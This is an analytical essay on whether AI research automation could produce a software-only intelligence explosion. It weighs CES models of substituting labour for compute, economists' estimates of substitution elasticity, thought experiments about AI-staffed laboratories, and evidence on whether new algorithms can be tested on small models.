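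In this model, lasting acceleration requires AI systems both to become more efficient at tasks they can already do and to learn new ones. If they only become more efficient, the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. If they only learn new tasks, the same compute has to cover more of them, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. A software-only singularity is possible without automation ever being complete, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

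Tadepalli then estimates both conditions from recent data. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and on an assumption about how research work is spread over short and long tasks. That assumption is fitted to only 96 tasks, so the capability estimate, though higher, is not necessarily more reliable.

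Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated draws from the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a singularity, because the data are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. In 37 percent, only efficiency falls short. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

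Compute in this model means only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model does not describe when a shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent a singularity. The omission also affects the estimate of efficiency returns, which compares efficiency gains with growth in staff alone, even though laboratories' experiment compute was growing over the same period. If that growth accounted for just 7 percent of the gains, the central estimate on fixed hardware would fall below 1.

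## How far can more or better thinking replace experiments?

Real researchers can shorten testing to some extent by thinking harder, which the two-stage model does not allow. They need fewer tests if they choose ideas more carefully, and they don't have to repeat a run if they find a bug before it starts. These savings raise the maximum speed by an amount that depends on how well cognitive labour can replace compute when there is a thousand times as much labour and no more chips.

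### A formula for partial substitution

Economists describe partial substitution with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is physical compute and L is cognitive labour, each as a multiple of today's level. The weight α is between 0 and 1. At the start, 1 percent more compute speeds up progress by about α percent, and 1 percent more labour speeds it up by about (1 − α) percent. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the two inputs are complements.

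To find the maximum speed, keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains:

maximum speed = α^(1/ρ)

The case ρ = −1 is the two-stage model, in which designing and testing happen in sequence. If testing takes a share α of today's doubling time, a doubling takes (1 − α)/L + α/K of that time, and the pace is one divided by this sum. In the worked example α was 0.1, so the maximum speed is 0.1^(−1) = 10, as before. If ρ is between −1 and 0, labour can replace some of the compute used for testing.

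When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the function becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. Adding labour can then speed up progress without limit, even if K stays fixed. If α is one half, a hundred times the labour makes progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times the labour makes it a hundred times as fast.

Davidson sets α at one half. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a central estimate of two thirds. This estimate is based on a guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of AI laboratories' research spending, and on the principle that an input's share of spending should match its effect on output in a competitive market. The table gives the maximum speed for both values and for an α of 0.2.

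| ρ | σ | Maximum speed if α = 2/3 | If α = 0.5 (Davidson) | If α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 | 25 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 6 | 56 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8 | 32 | 3,125 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 15 | 102 | about 46,000 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Arguments about compute bottlenecks usually concern ρ, but α matters as much. At a ρ of −0.4, unlimited labour makes progress less than three times as fast at one value of α in the table and 56 times as fast at another.

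### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only singularity is unlikely because thinking and experimental data are probably complements. If they are, software progress can accelerate only until compute runs short, and then someone has to obtain more chips. How soon this happens depends on σ, and Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research. (When Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on four AI laboratories, their two versions of the model gave conflicting answers.)

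Epoch therefore turns to the rest of the economy, where complements are common. It cites a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. According to Epoch, a value this low would end a software-only singularity before software efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch adds that software libraries, and more recently language models, have already automated much of the programming in research without an explosion of progress. It concedes that all this evidence is of low quality, and that AI research might be an exception where σ is 1 or higher.

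A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. With α at one half, the maximum speed is about five. Davidson does not know how Epoch derives "less than an order of magnitude" from this, but combining the CES function with the growth law is one way.

In the combined model, progress accelerates only if r times labour's effect on the pace of research is above 1. Here r measures the returns to labour and compute together, and labour's effect is the percentage by which research speeds up when labour grows by 1 percent. This effect starts at 0.5, so r must be above 2 for any acceleration. The effect falls to 0.33 when labour has grown fivefold and to 0.27 when it has grown tenfold. If r is 3, progress therefore stops accelerating once labour and software have each grown fivefold. If r is 3.5, it stops accelerating before they have grown tenfold.

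If automation suddenly multiplied labour by a thousand, the pace would jump to about 4.5 times today's and then decline. The next table shows the immediate effect of such jumps for other values of ρ, with α set to one half.

| Labour (multiple of today) | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
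| 100,000 | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value hardly matters when labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but matters a great deal above 100,000 times. The table supports his claim about the larger increases better than his claim about the smaller ones, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at a ρ of 0 as at −0.2. At a ρ of −0.2, the feedback loop is also weaker by then, since labour's effect has fallen to 0.2 and progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 5.

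All these figures hold K fixed as a quantity of FLOP. The speeds would be higher if K were the number of experiments instead and, as Davidson argues, better software reduced the compute each one needs.

### From factories to AI laboratories

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), the published version of the manufacturing estimate, puts σ between 0.5 and 0.7, so Epoch's figure is at the top of the range. With α at one half, this range implies maximum speeds between two and five. The paper compares plants in places with different wages to see how far they replace labour with capital where wages are higher. For a single plant, σ is about 0.3 to 0.5. It is higher for the whole sector because plants that use a lot of capital gain market share when wages rise.

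Other economists get very different estimates of σ. Oberfield and Raval cite one of 0.84 for the whole US economy and one of 1.25 from a comparison across countries. With α at one half, the first implies a maximum speed of 38 and the second implies no maximum, so a small error in σ makes a large difference to the maximum speed.

Davidson objects to using any of these numbers because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, whereas a software-only singularity would change it by several orders of magnitude. In a CES function with α at one half, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4, by 40 percent if ρ is −0.2, and by 41 percent if ρ is 0. Hardly any real data could distinguish these cases, yet the ceiling on the speed-up is 6-fold in the first and 32-fold in the second, and the third has no ceiling. Oberfield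 and Raval also don't assume that one CES function describes the whole sector; their σ measures how the mix of inputs responds to a small change in prices.

This objection weakens the evidence for a low ceiling but isn't evidence for a high one. Substitution might also get harder as labour grows, because researchers could make good use of the first tenfold increase and then run out of ways to save compute. And if some tests remain necessary however good the researchers are, there is a ceiling whether or not the CES function holds.

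### Adapting to abundant labour

A laboratory that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would at first use them in a research process built for a few thousand people. In the theory set out in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003), each production technique suits a particular mix of capital and labour and works much worse with any other, so σ is well below 1 in the short run. Over time people discover techniques that suit the new mix, and σ rises to exactly 1 in the long run.

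Davidson applies this to AI research. Millions of AI researchers might add little at first, but once they had reorganised research to make use of abundant thinking, no hard ceiling would remain. Factories take years or decades to adapt in this way, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems might need only days or weeks.

However, Jones's result that the long-run σ is 1 holds only if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which exceptionally good ideas are rare but not vanishingly rare. He developed the theory to reconcile several conflicting facts about economic growth, and he describes existing estimates of σ as inconclusive. Oberfield and Raval support a weaker version of his result, finding that σ lies between their main estimate and 1 when they allow for changes in the available technology.

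Reorganising research might also take longer than a few weeks of fast thinking. A laboratory can only find out whether a new way of choosing experiments works by using it on a number of real experiments, and the chips limit how quickly those can run.

Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he thinks should be credited to Greenblatt. In it, an unlimited number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, replacing the experiment completely. He calls it a toy example that nobody could carry out in practice. It also doesn't help when the stock of chips is fixed, because AI researchers also run on chips, and simulating a training run in thought would take far more operations than running it.

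Even a σ of 1 would not guarantee a software-only singularity. With the Cobb-Douglas form in the growth law and physical compute fixed:

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λ(1 − α) − β)

Progress accelerates only if r × (1 − α) is above 1. If α is two thirds, r must be above 3, and according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, all its estimates of r are below that. If α is one half, r must be above 2, which is equivalent to halving r. Eth and Davidson's adjustment for fixed hardware also halved their best guess for r.

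### Smarter and faster researchers

Economists' estimates of σ describe the effect of adding workers. AI systems could also become smarter and think faster, and Davidson expects compute to limit these gains less than it limits the gains from adding workers. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. That sixfold gain, from human talent alone, exceeds the fivefold ceiling that Epoch's σ implies. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the sixfold gain is measured against a company staffed only with median researchers, and a real company already employs some better ones.

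These eight estimates are weak evidence because they are guesses about a hypothetical company. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that there are hardly any data on whether doubling researchers' intelligence helps as much as doubling their number. It could help much more. But if progress is measured in intelligence rather than effective compute, past progress has arguably been slower, which would lower r.

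Faster thinking has a clearer limit, because a researcher who thinks fifty times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. According to the same article, even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a well-known AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

In the CES function, smarter and faster researchers count as more labor (L), so they run into the same ceiling as a larger workforce. Intelligence can raise the ceiling only by reducing the compute needed for each software doubling.

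### Research taste and other ways to save compute

Research taste is the ability to judge, before running an experiment, whether it is worth the compute. A researcher with good taste tests fewer ideas that fail.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) suggests that, if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace people in finding new research directions. But good ideas alone would not amount to taste. A commenter on an online post about AI research argues that taste comes mostly from experience with experiments, and that thinking longer about an experiment's design soon stops helping. If so, a thousandfold increase in labour would not improve taste a thousandfold, because the number of results to learn from would stay about the same. However, every copy of an AI researcher could learn from every result, whereas a person sees only a small part of a laboratory's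 experiments.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, describes other ways abundant labour could save compute. AI systems could watch every experiment and stop it as soon as the outcome was clear. They could remove subtle bugs and make every experiment as informative as today's best. They could also choose work that needs no large experiments, such as scaffolding. Some interviewees expected the gains from better design and implementation to be small.

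Davidson adds that AI researchers could optimise every part of the code. Faster code lets the same chips do more useful operations per second. Testing it takes little compute, because a programmer only has to check that a short run gives the same result in less time.

An example with invented figures shows how such savings combine. Suppose a laboratory runs ten near-frontier experiments for each idea that succeeds, because the other nine fail. Bugs add 20 percent more runs, and the code runs at 40 percent of the chips' top speed. The unit in the table is the chip time for one bug-free experiment at top speed.

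| Improvement (each added to those above) | Chip time per successful idea |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Better taste: four experiments per success instead of ten | 12 |
| Early stopping: failures end after a third of the run | 6 |
| No repeated runs because of bugs | 5 |
| Optimised code: chips at 80 percent of top speed | 2.5 |

Together these changes cut the chip time to one-twelfth. In the earlier example, testing would take 0.1 months per doubling instead of 1.2, and the maximum speed would rise from 10 to 120. That maximum is well above the ceilings from manufacturing. A car factory has no obvious equivalent of ending a failed experiment early.

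But each saving has a limit. A laboratory can at most eliminate all failed experiments and use a chip's full speed, so in this example at least one unit of chip time remains. These savings also shorten tests only once and don't change e, the growth in compute needed per test. If e is 1.2, test times return to their original length after about fourteen doublings.

A reliable theory of how models learn could save more compute. If researchers could calculate how a new optimiser would perform in a large model, they could skip the near-frontier experiment. They could also check several changes in one large run, because they could predict which ones were unlikely to interfere with one another. But they would have to test the theory too, and its predictions would be least certain for models unlike any they had already trained.

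### Are low ceilings implausible?

Drawing on conversations with AI researchers about savings of this kind, Davidson judges a maximum speed below 10 implausible, and even one below 30 somewhat implausible. If α is one half, a maximum speed above 30 requires ρ to be above about −0.2, which is how he gets his range of −0.2 to 0. Nearly all the economic estimates he knows of are below that range.

He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. The researchers Forethought interviewed guessed that abundant AI labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but they stressed their uncertainty. Their guesses are for abundant rather than unlimited labour, so the maximum speed could be higher, but the low end of their range fits Epoch's argument well.

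Davidson's inference of ρ from the maximum speed also depends on α, which measures how much compute matters today. If α is 0.2, a ρ of −0.4 gives a maximum speed of 56, so someone could reject a low maximum and still accept a σ close to Epoch's. If α is two thirds, a maximum speed above 30 requires a ρ above −0.12. So a plausible maximum speed doesn't by itself determine how well labour replaces compute.

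### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment, without any formula, to try to judge the effect of abundant labour. They compare three imaginary companies, each with a total of ten million H100-years of compute (an H100 is a type of Nvidia chip).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
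| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median employee of a leading AI company | like today's companies after rapid hiring | world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage from running a single experiment for many years.

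They guess that SlowCorp would achieve no more in its week than NormalCorp achieves in a tenth of its year, which makes NormalCorp at least ten times as productive with the same compute. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect it to multiply productivity by at least ten again, with a best guess of twenty. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, but that AutomatedCorp would gain little, has to explain why extra labour would stop helping much just above today's level. Aliens who thought fifty times as slowly as people could have the same argument about whether faster thinking would speed up their research, and those who expected little gain would be wrong.

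The CES function with a negative ρ has this asymmetry. If ρ is −0.4 and α is one half, cutting labour to a thirty-second of its level slows research about tenfold, while multiplying labour by 32 makes research only 3.2 times as fast. The two effects are equal only when ρ is 0. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make much slower progress and still expect little speed-up at AutomatedCorp.

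This answer needs a reason for today's labour and compute to be roughly in balance. One possibility is that companies spend on each until another dollar brings the same benefit from either. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would shrink the harvest a lot but a hundred times the water would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, because its compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and the field never depended on one narrow mix of inputs. Companies also can't hire people who think much faster. One commenter replies that near-frontier experiments may be the scarce input, and that their number did not grow with compute.

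Another commenter argues that SlowCorp does badly partly because nobody has developed research methods for its ratio of 625,000 H100s per researcher. If researchers had always been so scarce, companies would have automated far more of the routine work, and SlowCorp would do better. If that's right, the comparison measures what Jones would call a short-run loss, and the size of that loss is a poor guide to how much AutomatedCorp would gain. However, AutomatedCorp would have plenty of thinking time to adapt its methods.

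The guess of twenty also depends heavily on how good the researchers are. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that, because of duplicated work, fifty times as many workers produce only about three times as much. Since the workers are also fifty times faster, the total is about 160 times the labour. With α at one half, the CES function gives a speed-up of 13 if ρ is 0, 7 if ρ is −0.2, and 4 if ρ is −0.4. To reach twenty, better researchers would have to multiply the labour by a further 2.5 if ρ is 0 and by more than 600 if ρ is −0.2, while no improvement in quality would be enough if ρ is −0.4.

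All the numbers in the thought experiment are intuitions, including the tenfold difference that the argument starts from. The thought experiment does show that believing in a low ceiling means believing that research is already close to the point where better or faster researchers stop helping. It is less informative about whether acceleration would last, because AutomatedCorp has a fixed workforce for one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a large initial speed-up could fade quickly if ideas became harder to find.

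### Does only one route have to work?

The CES function with a negative ρ describes a process that is only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Davidson argues that AI research may have several independent routes to better systems, and that only one of them has to avoid the need for large experiments. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, design better experiments, improve scaffolding, or have models generate the training data for their successors. Each route has its own σ, and AI researchers would concentrate on the one where thinking best replaces compute.

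That route would also have to keep producing gains. Scaffolding can only bring out what an existing model can do, so its gains run out unless someone trains a better model. If a workforce a thousand times larger concentrated on one route, it would use up that route's easy improvements sooner and duplicate more work.

The routes may not be independent either. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on why he expects AI progress to stay closer to linear than exponential, Lambert (2026) argues that AI agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a trained model into a useful assistant, is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. Part of his argument rests on limits of current AI systems that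 a fully automated workforce would have overcome, but that workforce would still need to combine improvements. If two changes each help a model but might cancel out when combined, a laboratory has to train a model with both to find out.

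## Can new algorithms be tested on small models?

Researchers already run most of their tests on small models. In the two-stage model, the compute per test falls with each software doubling only if the models used for testing can keep getting smaller. But a test on a small model is useful only if its result also holds for a large model.

### Extrapolating from small runs

To predict whether a new method will help a large model, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, and fit a curve to each set of results. They usually measure the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. The loss tends to fall with training compute C along a curve of this form:

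loss = floor + A × C^(−a)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It exists because text is never fully predictable. The constant a determines how steeply the rest of the loss falls, and A sets its overall level.

The usual measure for comparing algorithms is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 is one software doubling. If both curves have the same slope a and the same floor, the gain is the same at every size, so a single test on a small model would be enough to measure it. If the slopes differ, the gain changes with size.

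The table uses two invented curves that cross at 10^20 FLOP, with a = 0.07 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one.

| Training FLOP | Old method: loss above the floor | New method: loss above the floor | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 0.22 |
| 10^18 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 0.36 |
| 10^19 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 2.8 |
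| 10^24 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 7.7 |
| 10^26 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 22 |

In the three smallest runs, the new method needs more compute than the old one, nearly three times as much at 10^18 FLOP. A researcher who tested it at only one of these sizes would drop it, but with all three they would see the gap narrow and could predict from the slopes that at 10^26 FLOP the new method needs only 1/22 of the compute. The three pairs of runs take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in total, less than 1/40,000 of the compute for a near-frontier experiment of 10^24 FLOP.

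However, the prediction is sensitive to small errors in the slope. If the researcher has the right loss at 10^18 FLOP, but the new method's true slope is 0.08 or 0.10 instead of 0.09, the gain at 10^26 is about 3 or 100 instead of 22. Mismeasuring the loss above the floor by about 2 percent at each end of the tested range, in opposite directions, is enough to get the slope wrong by that much. If the tests were a hundred times smaller, the same error in the slope would give a range from about 2 to 160. Smaller tests therefore have to be more precise to be equally informative.

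### Innovations that work better at scale

Some real architectures have different slopes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted slopes of 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much.

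Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They first removed later improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, and found that most had made training less than twice as efficient. The improvements also overlapped. Together with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

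They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. The total gain at that scale is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

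In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that training data should grow as fast as model size. Later studies attributed Kaplan's error partly to extrapolating from small models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following Kaplan's rule would use 3.7 times as much compute as needed at their 2023 budget, and more than 100 times as much at 10^26 FLOP.

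Gundlach and colleagues' total is also an extrapolation from small runs. In a newsletter article on software progress, Epoch AI criticises an earlier version of the study for extending its curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the slopes, the total gain became 485 with a difference 25 percent smaller and 35,860 with one 25 percent larger. They also treat some small differences in slope as negligible. Their fitted slopes are 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern version. If these slopes are accurate, the modern version's gain rises from 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP to about 2 at 10^22.

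In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which mainly help large models, and "compute-independent" ones, which help models of every size. They then tested the innovations individually on models with about 50 and 110 million parameters.

| Innovation | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
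|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the model in a stable range) | no | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | no | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention (faster attention code) | no | 3.48 | 1.80 |

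The first two innovations made the smaller model worse and had almost no effect on the larger one, as expected. But the supposedly compute-independent combination lost about half its gain when the model roughly doubled in size. All runs lasted 50,000 steps, so the larger model was probably trained on less data per parameter, which might explain some of the change.

This evidence is weak because it covers only two model sizes and no compute-dependent innovation had a reported gain above 1. The results are also inconsistent. Sanderson and colleagues report a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, but that model reached a lower loss than the baseline, which means a gain above 1 by their own definition. Their classification is therefore based mostly on earlier papers. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the same team, attributes "perhaps"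 99 percent of past gains to compute-dependent innovations, but this is a rough guess.

Both studies may misjudge particular innovations. Gundlach and colleagues give a fixed gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and one that found a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain rose with compute. It also cites work in which filtering the training data helps at low compute but hurts when compute is large enough. A laboratory that tested filtering only on small models would wrongly adopt it for large training runs.

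### Optimisers and their settings

Better optimisers can also lose their advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers with AdamW, the standard choice, and found that the best gave larger speed-ups in smaller models but were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the bigger speed-ups in earlier papers came from comparing a carefully tuned new optimiser with a poorly tuned old one.

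The length of a run matters as well as the size of the model. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), AdamW initially trailed SOAP, a newer optimiser, but overtook it in longer runs. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends testing a grid of model sizes and amounts of data per parameter. Training the same model separately on one, two, four and eight times the standard amount of data, for example, takes fifteen times as much compute as the standard run alone.

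A good method can also fail at scale because of its hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and the best rate depends on the model's size. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, using 5 percent of the normal training data per trial, and fitted a rule to choose the rate for all other sizes. Together, the eight trials at each size took about 40 percent as much compute as one full run at that size.

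Theory can replace some of this search. Weight decay, for example, is a setting that slightly shrinks a model's parameters at every training step. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) shows that parameters trained with the AdamW optimiser are in effect an average of recent updates, and that the best period for this average changes little as the model and dataset grow. Researchers can therefore find the best period in a small run and use it to calculate the weight decay for a large one. AI researchers with plenty of time to think might find more rules of this kind, but this one covers only one setting of one optimiser.

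### Reinforcement learning

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. Forethought knows of no work that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute, though such work exists for the loss. It thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, but doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

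One reason to expect a minimum size is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose two models each make 64 attempts at every problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will solve fewer than 1 percent of the problems even once, whereas one that succeeds once in 20 attempts will solve 96 percent at least once. The weaker model has almost nothing to learn from, so testing the method on it would wrongly suggest that the method doesn't work.

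But this threshold depends on what a model can do, and only indirectly on its training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Researchers could therefore try methods on gpt-oss-20b that would have failed on GPT-3. When testing an idea only requires a sufficiently capable model, better software reduces the compute needed, as Davidson expects. This doesn't apply to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with the physical compute used in the run itself.

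### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how much compute was used to test successful ideas. It lists 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, it adds up the FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

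| Innovation | Year | FLOP for the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

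Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, which a short run can confirm, but some of the nine needed many chips at once. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if no project had used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

The Transformer is the most telling entry because it brought the largest scale-dependent gain on record, yet its inventors did not need an especially large experiment to find it. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the bigger of the two original Transformers took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and performed about as well as a group of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. This counts against Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop. However, Barnett's figure leaves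 out the much larger runs that were needed to confirm that the advantage would keep growing.

His data also omit the compute researchers spent on failed ideas and exploration, because they cover only published successes. A laboratory needs that compute too, because it does not know in advance which idea will be the next Transformer. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller tests.

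Experiments have also used more compute over time. Barnett finds that the compute per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no training compute. He cites an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Together, these figures imply that the compute per innovation grew about 1.8-fold with each doubling of software efficiency, whereas Davidson's argument has the compute per experiment halving. So there is no historical record of tests using less compute as software improved, though the larger experiments may not have been necessary, since researchers tend to use the chips they have.

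### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

Sceptics of a software-only singularity can accept that researchers find ideas easily and still argue that only large experiments show which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If those experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, better software doesn't reduce the compute they need.

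Davidson makes two replies in his Forethought note. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. Second, he says that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, software progress should have slowed, and it has not.

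He gives no data for this decline, but it is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, while sales of AI chips have recently doubled about once a year. If the world's stock of chips grew as fast as sales, the number of near-frontier experiments it could run would roughly halve every year. But a single laboratory's stock may grow faster than the world's. If it grows as fast as the laboratory's largest training run, the laboratory can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and this may have been true of the leading laboratories.

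Barnett's data also support the decline. The compute used for each innovation grew more slowly than the compute used for the largest training runs, so its share of those runs fell by almost 40 percent a year. All the 2024 innovations on his list took less than 10^24 FLOP, or 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run. But some of these tests were large relative to the developer's own largest run. DeepSeek-V3's final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP if each chip performed 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. DeepSeek's experiments on multi-token prediction for that model took 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6 percent as much.

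It is harder to show that progress did not slow. The best-known estimate, a threefold efficiency gain each year, comes from a statistical model that assumes a constant rate of progress, so it could not have detected a slowdown. Newer estimates are mostly higher, and Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. The newer estimates suggest that progress has sped up, if anything, but they partly reflect better data and additional training after the main run, and their error ranges are too wide to show a trend.

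*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This gives some support to Davidson. Larger training runs can't account for the gain, because it is measured at a fixed and now very modest level of performance. The figure is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that progress at small scale has been slow. Data quality may explain some of the difference, because Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data. Total compute also grew throughout the period, so the researchers who found these improvements had more of it to experiment with each year.

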